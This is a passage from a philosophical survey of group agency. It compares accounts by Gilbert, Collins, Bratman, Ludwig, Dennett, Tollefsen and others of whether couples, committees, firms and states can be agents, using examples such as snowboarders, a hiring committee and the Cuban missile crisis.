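The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela developed a related idea, the we-mode group. Two hikers acting in what he calls the I-mode may help each other up a hill for their own reasons, and one can succeed even if the other turns back. In the we-mode, they accept the climb as their group's goal, act for that reason, and count it as achieved for either only if it is achieved for both. Gilbert considered Tuomela's early work significantly different from hers because it did not treat rights and obligations as part of acting together.

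### Collins's three kinds of group

Stephanie Collins requires a decision procedure, which a joint commitment need not include. Her *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, divides all groups into three kinds:

- A collective consists of agents united under a rationally operated decision procedure that belongs to the group and can take moral considerations into account. A university is an example.
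- A coalition lacks such a procedure, but each of its members holds a particular goal, this is common knowledge, and each is disposed to work with the others to achieve it. Liberals are an example.
- A combination is any other collection of agents, such as humankind.

In Collins's view, only collectives are agents. She includes the condition about moral considerations because her book asks which groups can have moral duties, and it can be dropped if the question is only whether a group has goals. She argues that even highly structured coalitions are not moral agents, and she discusses Gilbert's plural subjects under the heading of coalitions. So Jack and Sue's commitment to the walk would not make them an agent in her view, although their settled way of choosing at forks might.

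Suppose three friends with snowboards are at the top of a mountain and want to get down to base camp. One prefers to go through the trees, another prefers the open slope, and the third doesn't mind. They talk until they agree on the open slope, then ride down it together. This is enough to make them a collective. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, gives three conditions for a procedure to unite people in Collins's sense. The members must be committed, at least tacitly, to abide by it. It must work separately from any one member's personal way of deciding. And carrying out its decisions must require the members to act.

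The snowboarders meet all three conditions. Each commits to the outcome by joining in the conversation, and the third friend can do so by saying nothing. No one's private deliberation settles the route, and the group can take it only if the members ride. The procedure is rational as long as they don't choose the open slope and also decide to avoid it. If they find the slope closed, they can stop and talk again, keeping their goal but changing their means. The friend who wanted the trees may still want them, but follows the others.

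By contrast, three strangers are a coalition if they each want to reach the camp before dark, see that the others want the same, and keep within sight of one another in case someone falls. At the closed slope, each has to decide separately what to do, perhaps after guessing what the others will do. They may all choose the same detour, but if they split up, none of them has abandoned an earlier way of deciding, because they never shared one.

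For Collins, a collective can last from a few minutes to a few centuries and can be run by conversation, by a dictator, or by anything in between. In *Group Duties*, a review of the book, Gendreau (2020) reports the limits Collins places on leader-run groups. The whole procedure may be in the leader's head, but the leader must think about what to do as the leader, not in his or her own interest, and the members must be committed to the procedure and able to leave. By this test, even the workshop where the staff do whatever the owner wants may be a collective, if he decides as its manager and would turn down a job that suits him but would ruin the business.

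Gendreau worries that Collins doesn't make clear how much members must know about a procedure to be committed to it. Suppose a leader sincerely tries to serve the group but decides by rolling dice. A member who knows this and stays seems to be in a different position from one who doesn't know and would leave on finding out. Whatever the members know, though, the dice are a problem for goal-directedness. If dice settle every decision, the group doesn't act on anything it has learned about its situation, and it can reach its goal only by luck.

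### The general whom nobody wanted most

Collins had already defended informal groups in a debate about military alliances. The political theorist Toni Erskine argued that a "coalition of the willing", an alliance of states formed for one operation, is not a moral agent, partly because its members decide by bargaining and have no established procedure. Collins answers with an imaginary case in *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?* (2014). The United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey plan to intervene in Syria and must agree on an officer to lead the operation. Their preferences are as follows.

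| | United States | Saudi Arabia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gen. Washington | Gen. Riyadh | Gen. Ankara |
| Second | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas |
| Third | Riyadh or Ankara | Washington or Ankara | Washington or Riyadh |

They negotiate and give their reasons, but nobody's preferences change. Since they need a consensus, they each grudgingly compromise and appoint General Texas. He gives poorly considered orders, and many soldiers and civilians die.

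Each state can truthfully say that it would have appointed someone else if it had chosen alone. Collins concludes that we can make sense of the appointment only by viewing the three states as a group that made a decision. She also thinks the group is to blame for the appointment, and that punishing the three states separately would ignore how much the need for a joint decision constrained each one.

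The example is only weak evidence of an additional agent. Each state ranks Texas above both of the other states' favourites, so the states' own preferences and the need for consensus explain the appointment, just as the members' views explained the family's decision about a car. The blame is harder to divide among the states, but whether a group is responsible is a separate question from whether it has goals.

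Collins's reply about procedures is more persuasive. If "informal" means that the same initial opinions can lead to different outcomes, then many legislatures are informal too, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a law from what each legislator wants it to say. If it means that the law does not bind members to the group's decisions, it is irrelevant, because members can be committed without a law. Erskine accepts that states are agents, so she can't exclude the alliance merely because it bargains. A capacity to keep directing the operation would support the alliance's agency. If General Texas fell ill, for example, and the three governments met again to replace him, they would be using their way of deciding to pursue a goal that had outlasted their first plan.

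### Rational unity as an achievement

For Carol Rovane, an agent needs rational unity, whatever procedure or commitment produces it. A rationally unified agent resolves conflicts among its beliefs, aims and plans. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at ten, wants to catch it, and plans to arrive at eleven has such a conflict to resolve. Rovane (2014) argues that this unity is always a product of "effort and will", even in a single human being. People can achieve it within a group, a whole human life, or only part of one.

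This argument applies even to a group of two. Suppose two historians writing a textbook together disagree about the causes of a war. Whenever the disagreement affects a chapter, they work through the evidence until they have a position that fits the rest of the book, and then both write from it. If they keep this up, the pair has a point of view that neither holds outside the project.

According to Rovane, unity in the group typically prevents unity in its members' whole lives. One historian reasons from the textbook's view of the war on Monday morning and lectures from her own view that afternoon. Her day as a whole is inconsistent, though each part of it may be consistent. Rovane therefore objects to List and Pettit, who accept real group agents but treat each human being as a natural person whose unity is not in question.

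Rovane's view sets few limits on a group's size but requires its members to be closely integrated. Collins says her own collectives differ from the groups in Rovane's earlier work, which emphasised unifying projects, because a collective doesn't need one. The snowboarders have to agree on a route, but they don't have to reconcile their beliefs on anything else, and none of them has to set aside a part of life for the group. A couple who have raised children and run a farm together for twenty years may come much closer to what Rovane describes than an alliance of three states does.

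### The riders and the strangers on the beach

Other philosophers doubt that a decision procedure matters so much. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, describes an accident on a trail ride with two friends. Jane fell from her horse and was in pain. Alice caught the loose horse and took a second set of reins, while Schwenkenbecher checked on Jane, called an ambulance and went to the road to meet it. When the paramedics arrived, a passing cyclist helped them carry the stretcher.

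Schwenkenbecher had told Alice to take care of the horses while she attended to Jane. On Collins's account, this instruction seems enough to make the two of them a collective, led for the moment by one member. If they had instead divided the tasks in the same way by exchanging glances, they would apparently have been only a coalition, with no duty as a group to help Jane. Schwenkenbecher finds it hard to believe that a few words could make such a difference. She thinks it matters more what each person knew about the situation and could expect of the other.

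Collins replies that being united under a procedure doesn't depend on speech. A secret ballot involves almost no communication, and a group could decide by gestures. A group is united under a procedure if its members are committed to it, contribute to it and can act for the group when they carry out its results. The riders had probably been choosing their trails and speeds by consensus before the accident. If so, they were already a collective when Jane fell, and stayed one whether Alice got her instructions in words or by a glance. Collins admits that she can't be entirely sure of this from the description, and that some groups will be borderline cases.

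This answers the objection about words, but it makes agency harder to observe from outside. Two pairs of people could carry out rescues that looked identical, without speaking, even if only one pair had a standing way of deciding. As with the lifeboat crew and the bathers, the difference would show only if the plan failed.

Björnsson raises a similar objection using a case much like Pettit's, in which strangers form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. No one has committed to a procedure, but each person responds to the people nearby and to the swimmer's need. Björnsson argues that if "decision" covers the unconscious choices that guide much of what a person does, then the group seems to have decided to save the swimmer. If it means something more deliberate, he argues, people often do the right thing without a decision. Someone may return a stranger's wallet without ever considering keeping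 it. He also denies that procedures are especially reliable. Strangers may act together very reliably when they can all see what to do, while a group that insists on consensus may never agree.

Collins answers that a decision governs what the decider does later and belongs to a web of beliefs, preferences and intentions. The strangers can produce an outcome together, but that doesn't make them an agent, since the weather produces outcomes too. Her reply fits the definition of a goal-directed agent, which requires internal states that guide action, because only the individual people in the chain have such states. But Björnsson is right that having a procedure doesn't make a group reliable. Three snowboarders can have a way of deciding and still be arguing at the top of the mountain when it gets dark.

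Björnsson suggests a better argument for Collins's position. Perhaps the group itself responds to reasons, rather than each member separately, only when the members have a mutual commitment about how to respond to one another's contributions. Gilbert's commitment and Collins's procedure would then complement each other, because the commitment gives members a reason to stick to the procedure's result when they would have chosen differently, and the procedure gives them a new result when the situation changes.

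### Agents that last one afternoon

If conversation is enough, group agents may be forming and dissolving all the time. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, accepts this for what he calls plural agents. Two people who hold up a long board and nail it in place perform one action that belongs to neither of them alone, and the "we" who did it does not exist beyond that act. He distinguishes plural agents from collective agents, such as a senate or a company, which need a history of practice and typically outlast their members. A plural agent can become a collective one, as when four musicians who have played a quartet together form the Toledo Quartet, whose founders are all later replaced.

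Stoutland's example of the board involves a single action, and a goal-directed agent needs more than that. Suppose the last bus is cancelled and three strangers at the stop vote to share a taxi to the next town. On the way they find that a flood has closed the road. If they agreed only to share this taxi on this route, the agreement is now useless, and each of them has to work out what to do. But if they take it for granted that they will vote again, this time on whether to take the hill road or go back, then they had a decision procedure from the start.

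A procedure used only once can therefore make a group agent that lasts an afternoon, much as Pettit allows for groups that disband before they have to reconsider anything. The taxi party might even survive if one traveller got out at a village and another got in. Its agency would still be very limited, because it has one goal and almost no beliefs of its own. Everything it does may be easy to explain by saying that three people want to get home and are willing to keep to a vote.

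## The view that people act together without forming an agent

Michael Bratman has worked for three decades to explain how people act together in small groups, like the travellers in the taxi, through their individual plans. Other writers think individuals are enough to explain companies and states as well, which would mean there are no group agents of any size.

### Two people paint a house

Bratman starts from the plans of a single person. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), his example is his own plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. He has decided to go but not how he will get from the airport to her house. The plan still guides his thinking, because he has to buy a ticket to Boston and can't also buy one to Paris for the same days. A rational planner works out the means to an end in time, keeps plans consistent with one another, and doesn't reopen a settled plan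 without new information.

Bratman argues that two people can act together using only ordinary plans of this sort, if the plans have the right content and depend on each other in the right way. He gives five conditions, which he applied in an earlier lecture (Bratman 2014) to two people, here called Rosa and Tim, painting a house.

- Each intends that they paint the house. Rosa's intention concerns the whole job, not just her half. "They paint" has a weak sense here, which would also cover two strangers who happened to paint the same house, so the condition doesn't assume what it is supposed to explain.
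- Each intends that they do it partly by way of the other's intention. This excludes the case where one person "goes to San Francisco with" another by throwing him into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they work. If Rosa wants the front wall red and Tim wants it blue, their plans don't fit yet, but both intend to find plans that do, so they have a reason to bargain.
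- Each keeps the intention as long as the other does, and only that long, other things being equal. Perhaps painting alone is no fun, or neither can manage the ladder alone, or they have promised each other.
- All this is out in the open between them.

If these conditions hold, the ordinary demands of rationality on each person are enough to make them act together. Tim can't reach the gable unless someone holds the ladder, and Rosa knows this. Since she intends that they paint the house, and that Tim play his part, she would be neglecting a means to her own end if she left him to struggle. If she has lent the ladder to a neighbour for the week, her plans are inconsistent. The same demands apply to Tim. They therefore help each other and adjust their work, and both judge success by whether the house gets painted, though neither has asked what the pair wants. They can also have different reasons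 for painting, as in Bratman's example, where one painter can't stand the colour and the other can't stand the mildew.

It may seem odd that Rosa can intend that they both paint, since Tim decides whether he paints. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. Rosa can be fairly confident that if she keeps her intention, Tim will keep his, partly because she keeps hers, so her intention helps to settle what both of them do. This answer works well once they are both committed, but it is less clear how they become committed if each is waiting for the other. In practice, one of them probably suggests painting on Saturday and the other agrees.

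The conditions may also seem too complicated for people who are thinking only about painting. Bratman allows that most of the content can be implicit, showing only in a readiness to adjust or in annoyance at having got in the other's way.

Bratman doesn't include Gilbert's joint commitment among his conditions. The cellist in a string quartet keeps time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece together, and this would explain their coordination even if all four players insisted that they owed one another nothing. People who act together often have obligations to one another, and a promise can support the fourth condition, but Bratman thinks these obligations need a separate moral justification.

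### What the five conditions leave open

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together. They show that Rosa and Tim can paint a house together without forming a third agent, but not that a pair can never be an agent. According to Butterfill, Bratman has considered that his theory might also yield group agents as a by-product. Bratman argues on grounds of simplicity that if individual plans explain the painting, the explanation needs nothing new.

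The fourth condition also gives a more direct reason to doubt that the painters are a group agent, because it limits the pair's internal robustness. Their goal survives some changes in what each of them wants. For example, Rosa might stop minding the colour and start thinking about the sale price. But if she loses interest in the job, Tim's intention will normally lapse too, because each person's intention depends on the other's and nothing else keeps the pair painting.

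Butterfill describes another way for two people to deal with a pile of dirty dishes. They ascribe preferences to the pair, use them to rank the combinations of actions they could take, and each do their part in the best combination. These preferences need not match their own. In an example he takes from the economist Robert Sugden, every member of a group might prefer wine bars to pubs while the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs higher. If two people consistently acted this way, an economist could model them as one chooser, and Butterfill thinks we could then infer that such a chooser exists. He concludes that we may need different theories of shared intention even for groups of two or three.

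Few couples may do this thoroughly, but parents do something similar when they ask what would be best for the family and then choose a school that neither would have chosen alone.

### Rules in place of a shared intention

Bratman offers his conditions for duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors, and they fit a company badly. *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) explains that an institution's intention can survive changes in who takes part, and that some participants may not share it or even know what it is. Many of them never meet. The driver who brings flour to the bakery chain's new shop in Lisbon may not care whether the chain succeeds in Portugal.

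In his 2022 book, *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman therefore explains institutions as built from social rules. He follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard, criticising themselves and others for departing from it. At the bakery chain, people might treat the board's majority vote as the way to decide on new shops. Roth (2023), reviewing the book, describes a kernel of people who share a policy of following such a rule, and a penumbra of others who go along for their own reasons, such as convenience.

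A decision reached under the rule may then play the same role in the chain as an intention does in a person. Managers look for premises and staff in Lisbon and turn down projects that would use up the same money. Bratman thinks this similarity is enough to make the decision an intention of the institution.

He therefore accepts that institutions are agents but denies that they are rational subjects in the way people are. For example, a medical supply company may intend to send supplies abroad because some of its members want to reduce suffering and others want to keep promises to donors. The company itself may never have settled on either as its reason. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) describes the resulting view as a holistic theory made from individualistic building blocks, in which institutions have only a limited range of mental states.

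Brown objects that Bratman can't explain what evidence an institution has. It can't be whatever the institution's procedures admit, because an oil company might refuse to consider well-established facts about the climate. It also can't be everything that any member knows. If one member of a department harasses another and neither tells anyone, both know about it, but the department has no evidence of it and we would not expect it to act. Brown also argues that Bratman can't distinguish a company that adopts a green policy for the sake of the environment from one that adopts it to attract customers, even if both announce the same aim.

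The problem about evidence matters for goal-directedness because an agent's representations are supposed to match the world. A company that accepts whatever would be profitable if true lacks such representations. But such a company would soon run into trouble, and most companies track their stock and sales closely. So companies may respond to evidence even if Bratman's theory leaves this out.

### Companies and states without group agents

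Thomas Hobbes explained the unity of a state without attributing a mind to it. In *Leviathan* (1651), he traced the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and applied it to anyone who speaks and acts, either in his own name or as the representative of someone or something else. A multitude becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative. Its unity is "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". Even a bridge, which has no aims, can be a person in this sense, because an overseer can act on its behalf. On this view, which later writers call the fiction theory, we may speak as if the state wants something, but the people who represent it do the wanting and deciding.

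The theory works best when the representative is one person. If the representative is an assembly that has to override its members' votes to escape the discursive dilemma, it is harder to say whose view it expresses, if not the group's.

Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by analysing sentences. "Rosa and Tim painted a house" can mean that each painted a house alone, in which case there were two events with one agent each. It can also mean that there was one event, with Rosa and Tim as its only agents. On the second reading they did something together, but the sentence mentions no third agent.

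"The chain signed a lease" is harder to explain, because its subject is singular and only one director signed. Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) relies on proxy agency, where one person's act in an accepted role counts as the act of others. On this view, as Roth reports, all the members of an institution are agents of whatever it does. This seems a strange description of the flour driver, who may never have heard of the lease. Bratman's distinction between kernel and penumbra fits him better.

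Ludwig's analysis removes one reason for believing in group agents, that ordinary sentences about groups can be true only if such agents exist, but it doesn't show that there are none. Butterfill makes the same point about Ludwig's treatment of pairs: it allows us to reject plural agents but doesn't require us to. List's argument for group agents is about explanation, so it would still hold even if every ordinary sentence about groups could be paraphrased without referring to a group agent.

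Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, accepts that groups act but doubts that they need minds to do so. For example, a tenure committee has reasons for recommending a candidate, and Amazon had reasons for buying Whole Foods. On the standard theory, behaviour is an action only if mental states such as beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Defenders of group action usually reply that whatever plays the role of a belief in a group is a belief. Silver thinks this will not persuade their opponents, many of whom already reject that view of the mind. One reason they reject it is Ned Block's thought experiment in which the citizens of China copy the interactions of the neurons in a brain, apparently without producing any feeling.

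Silver proposes instead that an action is behaviour that is sensitive to reasons in the right way, and that a group's members can make its behaviour sensitive in this way. If the tenure committee learns that a candidate copied half her articles, its members will see how this bears on their recommendation and change it.

This is close to List's view. List's definition leaves open what an agent's states consist of, and Silver says that groups have states that play the role of our mental states. List and Silver could agree about everything the committee does and how it does it, but disagree about whether to call any of it a mind.

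Some economists have also denied that a firm is anything like a person. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, argued that an employer who tells a typist which letter to type has no more power over her than a shopper has over the grocer. Either side can end the arrangement. They argued that firms arise from a problem with joint work. When two men load heavy cargo onto a truck together, nobody can tell how much each man lifts, so each is tempted to do less. Someone has to watch them, and will do it properly if he keeps whatever money is left after paying everyone else.

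In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a set of contracts among managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They thought that the firm behaves like a market, where many people's conflicting aims produce a result, and that treating the firm as a person with motives is a mistake.

This weakens List's evidence from economics. Many economists model the firm as a rational chooser, but some of them regard the model as shorthand. Still, the web of contracts doesn't settle everything a firm will do. An employment contract rarely specifies what the employee will do three years later, and mostly commits them to follow reasonable instructions. A lawyer who had read every contract the bakery chain signed before the board met still wouldn't know whether it would open a shop in Lisbon. She would also need to know how the chain makes decisions.

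### When a committee member lies about a premise

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that treating a group as an agent can lead to wrong predictions. He disputes List and Pettit's claim that a group shows a mind of its own when it corrects the contradictions in its members' votes. He points out that the procedures that keep a group consistent also give its members a reason to lie.

In the hiring committee example, if everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the committee hires the applicant, although Ada and Ben both think it shouldn't. Ada, who doubts only the applicant's teaching, can prevent the hire by voting against her belief about the research.

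| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | no (believes yes) | no |
| Ben | no | yes |
| Chloe | yes | yes |
| Committee | no | yes |

The committee now rejects the applicant on the ground that she is not a good researcher, though two of its three members think she is. Ben could have achieved the same result by lying about her teaching. If Ada cares only about the appointment, she never does worse by lying. Her lie ensures that the applicant is rejected whatever Ben does, whereas if Ada is honest, the applicant is rejected only if Ben lies. If Ada and Ben both dislike lying, each may stay honest in the hope that the other will lie, and the committee may then appoint the applicant neither of them wanted.

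Someone who knew what Ada wanted and how the procedure worked could have predicted the committee's verdict. An observer who knew the applicant's work and treated the committee as an agent trying to judge it would have expected a different one. Moen concludes that we often understand a group better by looking at its parts, which are agents themselves, than by ascribing beliefs to the whole.

His own example is a political party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them deny it in a vote because they don't want the party to support cutting emissions. Ada's lie changes the result, but these two already have a majority against the policy and could defeat it honestly, so their lie is only a precaution in case someone changes sides.

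Voting directly on the appointment would remove Ada's motive to lie, but Moen argues that the committee might then have no settled view on research or teaching, and so no reasons to give for its decision. Discussion doesn't help either, because she can lie there too. List and Pettit recognised the problem, and proved that members have no incentive to lie if the group treats each proposition independently and extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it. These conditions are hard to meet when one question depends on others. List and Pettit also suggested that people who want their colleagues' esteem might come to care more about the right reasons than about the result. Moen regards this as an idealisation, and notes that List and Pettit wanted a theory for people who behave strategically when it benefits them.

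A committee that occasionally reaches a false verdict can still be an agent, just as the kitchen robot is still an agent when a patch of sunlight on the tiles misleads it. Moen agrees that individuals also make mistakes. He imagines Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He says she differs from a committee because she contains no smaller agents with strategies of their own. This is true, but it's not clear why it matters. If Linda's wishes mislead her as often as strategic votes mislead a committee, ascribing beliefs to her should be no more reliable than ascribing them to the committee.

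The best reply separates how the committee reached its verdict from how the verdict affects what the members do afterwards. Ada's lie explains why the committee judged the research weak. But a week later the chair writes to the department that the committee is looking for a stronger researcher, and the three of them rewrite the advertisement to ask for more publications. When another applicant has a similar record, Chloe reluctantly marks him down because the committee has already decided that such a record isn't enough. If he is also the best teacher Ada has ever seen, she may regret her lie, since her colleagues can hold her to what she said. The committee's judgment, which the members now treat as binding, explains these later events quite well, while Ada's original strategy explains none of them.

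Moen could answer that the members are still the ones treating the judgment as binding. But he accepts that individual-level and group-level explanations can complement each other, and denies only that the group level adds anything in cases like Ada's vote. The group level does add something to an explanation of the weeks after the vote.

The objection still shows that some committees lack internal robustness. This one was supposed to find a good researcher and teacher, but a single member's wish changed its verdict. If that happens at most meetings, the committee isn't reliably pursuing its goal. A small committee is more vulnerable in one way, because one false vote in three can decide the outcome. But its size also makes lying harder, since Ben and Chloe have read the same articles and can ask Ada what is wrong with them.

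### Firms and governments as coalitions

Large organisations also have conflicts like Ada's with her committee. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. These groups bargain, and the terms they agree on are the firm's goals. The terms may include money for some and promises about policy for others. A firm might have separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, even though no one has worked out how to trade one off against another.

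Cyert and March thought that firms seldom resolve these conflicts fully. Each department works on its own part of the problem and aims for results that are good enough. The firm also attends to its goals one at a time. At the bakery chain, the shop managers want full shelves until closing time and the accountants want less waste. After a run of customer complaints, the chain bakes more, and after a bad quarter it bakes less. If business is good, there may be enough spare money to keep both sides content without settling the matter.

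A couple who argue about money might do much the same, saving hard in January and booking a holiday in March. If such unresolved conflict means the couple is not an agent, the chain should not count as one either.

States are no more united. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) gives three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the first, the United States is a single actor that compared its options and chose a naval blockade because it was firmer than diplomacy and less dangerous than an attack. The second explains the crisis through the routines of organisations such as the navy and the intelligence services.

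The third explanation is bargaining among officials. President Kennedy at first favoured an air strike, and so did his military chiefs. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade, while the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, thought that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. The air force would not promise that a limited strike would destroy all the missiles. Support for the blockade grew, and the president announced it on 22 October. On this reading, the policy came out of a contest between people with different jobs, worries and influence, and need not have been anyone's considered answer to the problem as a whole.

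Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison understated the president's power. Kennedy had appointed many of the people advising him, and he decided whose advice counted. But if one man's choice explains the blockade, we have even less reason to look for an agent beyond the individuals.

What happened after the decision strengthens the case for treating the United States as an agent. Ships moved into position, and diplomats sought the support of other governments. Many of the people carrying out these tasks had taken no part in the argument, and some might have preferred an air strike. When the blockade alone did not get the missiles out of Cuba, the government pursued the same goal by other means, and Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Officials bargained at each step, but the rest of the government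 then acted on the result.

### No sharp line at the size of a firm

A firm or a state, like a small group, may have no single aim, only members with aims of their own. Cyert and March's firms have no single aim, and Allison could explain what a superpower did by following the arguments within a group of not many more than a dozen people. Explaining an organisation through its members takes more work as it grows because an investigator has more to find out, but this does not obviously affect whether the organisation is an agent.

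Anyone who denies that a couple is an agent because two people's intentions explain everything it does should therefore accept the same conclusion about many firms. Another option is to count firms and states as agents because the people in them keep acting on the results of set procedures even when they would have chosen differently. Bratman draws a similar line between people who share an intention and institutions with rules for making decisions. But a group of three can have such a rule too. If the members of the hiring committee accept that two votes settle a question and then act on the result, the committee belongs with the bakery chain rather than with Rosa and Tim.

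## The view that agency is a matter of degree

If no sharp line separates the hiring committee from the bakery chain, perhaps groups are agents to different degrees. On one version of this view, a system is an agent to the extent that treating it as one helps us explain and predict what it does. A couple could then be an agent to some degree, just as a hill can be somewhat steep, and a claim about that degree could still be right or wrong.

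### Predicting a system from its goals

The idea comes from Dennett's work on individual minds. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares several ways of predicting what something will do. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner relies on its physical make-up. Someone who predicts when an alarm clock will ring relies on its design, and needn't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has pumped it full of liquid helium. Dennett focuses on the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent.

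To take this stance, we work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants, based on what it believes. Suppose the two parents who want bilingual children have just moved to Brussels. They care which schools teach in two languages and have had every chance to find out, so we assume that they know. We predict that they will apply to one of these schools, and we will probably be right, even though we don't know which parent will fill in the form.

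Unlike List, Dennett thinks that a system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs. He holds that these beliefs are objective, but that we can discover them only by trying to predict the system this way and seeing how well it works.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. The stance adds little for a thermostat, but with people it lets us make countless predictions that we have no other practical way of making. This difference makes it natural to think of agency as a matter of degree.

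Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling who uses the method with a Martian who charts the many paths that events might take. The Earthling's successful prediction would seem miraculous to someone who didn't know the method, because events could have unfolded in so many ways. Dennett concludes that patterns of belief and desire persist through much physical variation. The parents in Brussels might miss their train to the school's open day, or one of them might fall ill, but they will probably still apply. This prediction depends on the couple's robustness to such changes.

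### Interpreting organisations

Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argued that certain groups are literally agents, and that social scientists have good reason to explain events by the attitudes of groups. She developed the argument in her 2015 book *Groups as Agents*. In a review with the same title, Ritchie explains that Tollefsen starts from how we make sense of one another. We assume that a person is rational, ascribe the attitudes that a rational agent ought to have, and judge the result by how well it explains and predicts what the person does. Tollefsen thinks we interpret groups by the same rules, and that a group is an agent if interpreting it this way explains and predicts its behavior well.

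For example, suppose the price of butter doubles. An observer who knows none of the directors can still predict that the bakery chain will raise the price of croissants or make them smaller, as long as she knows that it wants to make a profit and watches its costs.

Ritchie points out that Tollefsen's book assumes this theory of mind without arguing for it, and doesn't say enough about who the interpreter is. Two analysts might disagree about whether Ford believes it should cut its SUV prices. We expect the question to have one answer, so Tollefsen may need to appeal to an idealised interpreter who makes no mistakes.

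But an interpreter who knew everything about Ford's employees could presumably predict what each would do, and wouldn't need to ascribe beliefs to Ford at all. It seems better to imagine an interpreter with good evidence but ordinary human limits. We could then ask two such people to predict what the parents will do over the next year, one who has studied the mother and father separately and one who knows only what they have decided together and how they usually settle disagreements. If the second person's predictions are at least as good, treating the couple as an agent is useful. The first person may often predict better, though, because there are only two people to study.

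A company with four thousand employees would rate much higher than a couple in this comparison, partly because nobody could study all the employees. Its degree of agency would then depend partly on the observer's limits, which is a weakness of the view. The problem is smaller if we give more weight to whether predictions still hold when the members and circumstances change, since that depends mainly on how the group works.

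Tollefsen also requires an agent to have a rational point of view, which lightning lacks. According to her earlier *Interpreting Organizations*, an agent deliberates from this point of view, which carries authority and responsibility. A hiring committee seems to have one when its members discuss what the committee should do rather than what each of them would like. Parents can have one too when they ask what is best for the family. However, the groups in Tollefsen's book are mostly structured bodies that can outlast their members, such as companies, governments and research teams.

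Some people accept that talk of organisations' attitudes is useful but think it is literally false. On this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the US Federal Reserve doesn't really believe that interest rates should stay low. The encyclopedia replies that we hold organisations responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that they have attitudes. This reply is weak, since the practice might rest on a mistake. A stronger reply is that attributing attitudes to an organisation keeps producing correct predictions about new situations, and something about the organisation has to explain that.

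### How readily people see agents

How readily people ascribe attitudes to a group is a poor measure of its agency. In *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, Malle (2010) describes experiments in which he and Joshua Knobe asked people whether twenty behaviours were intentional. Giving half of the participants a definition of "intentional" made no difference to how far they agreed. Malle and Knobe found that, when making these judgements, people look for a desire, a belief, an intention, awareness and, for difficult actions, skill.

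People therefore seem to share a concept of intentional action, and Knobe and Prinz's work suggests that they extend it to groups more easily than the concept of feeling. But these studies are evidence about how people judge groups, not about whether groups have intentions. Malle also reports that infants identify agents from simple cues such as faces and self-propelled movement, and that adults often judge very quickly. Someone who relies on movement alone may well see an agent in the traffic around an ambulance. On Dennett's and Tollefsen's view, agency depends on whether predictions made by treating something as an agent succeed.

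### Groups that are almost agents

The members of a group can all want the same thing and know how to get it, yet predicting what the group will do from these shared attitudes can give the wrong answer. Roelofs's *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* gives two examples. Five friends each wish that all five would go to a bar together, but none of them knows that the others want this too, so they all stay at home. Five soldiers each know about a weak spot in an enemy bunker, but they have lost contact with one another, so none of them attacks.

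These groups lack what Roelofs calls "corporality". A group has it if the members' shared beliefs and desires are openly known among them, they can settle on a coordinated plan, and they are motivated enough to do their parts instead of leaving the work to others. Such a group tends to do what its members' shared attitudes give them reason to do. A hundred people in one village might achieve this through regular conversation and concern for one another. Larger groups tend to need chains of command or an ideology such as nationalism.

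A group is quasi-agential if it has a high degree of corporality and its members agree about a lot, but it still falls short of agency in two ways. Suppose everyone in a village wants to keep the school open and taxes low. They may campaign for both without noticing that they can't have both, because nothing in the village reliably detects or corrects such conflicts. And if half of them want a wind turbine and half don't, the village has no view about the turbine. Counting a majority's view as the village's would give it more views, but would bring back the contradictions of the discursive dilemma.

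Roelofs thinks it is useful to explain what such a group does at the level of the group, even though one could in principle explain it through the individuals. A full individual explanation would have to include what each villager thinks about the others, what they think about that villager, and so on. A hundred villagers form 4,950 pairs, while a couple is only one pair, so the group-level explanation saves much less work for a couple.

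A couple easily counts as quasi-agential if they talk every day and agree about most things. For Roelofs, a group can jointly hold a belief or desire only if all or most of its members hold it, so the couple's shared desire to move to the country would end if both partners privately lost interest. If they still kept looking at houses because of their earlier decision, and revised their plans when those plans conflicted, they would be closer to a full agent. Roelofs thinks quasi-agential groups are likely to develop in this direction, because their members have reason to prevent self-defeating actions and can work together to do so.

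### Can a whole society be an agent?

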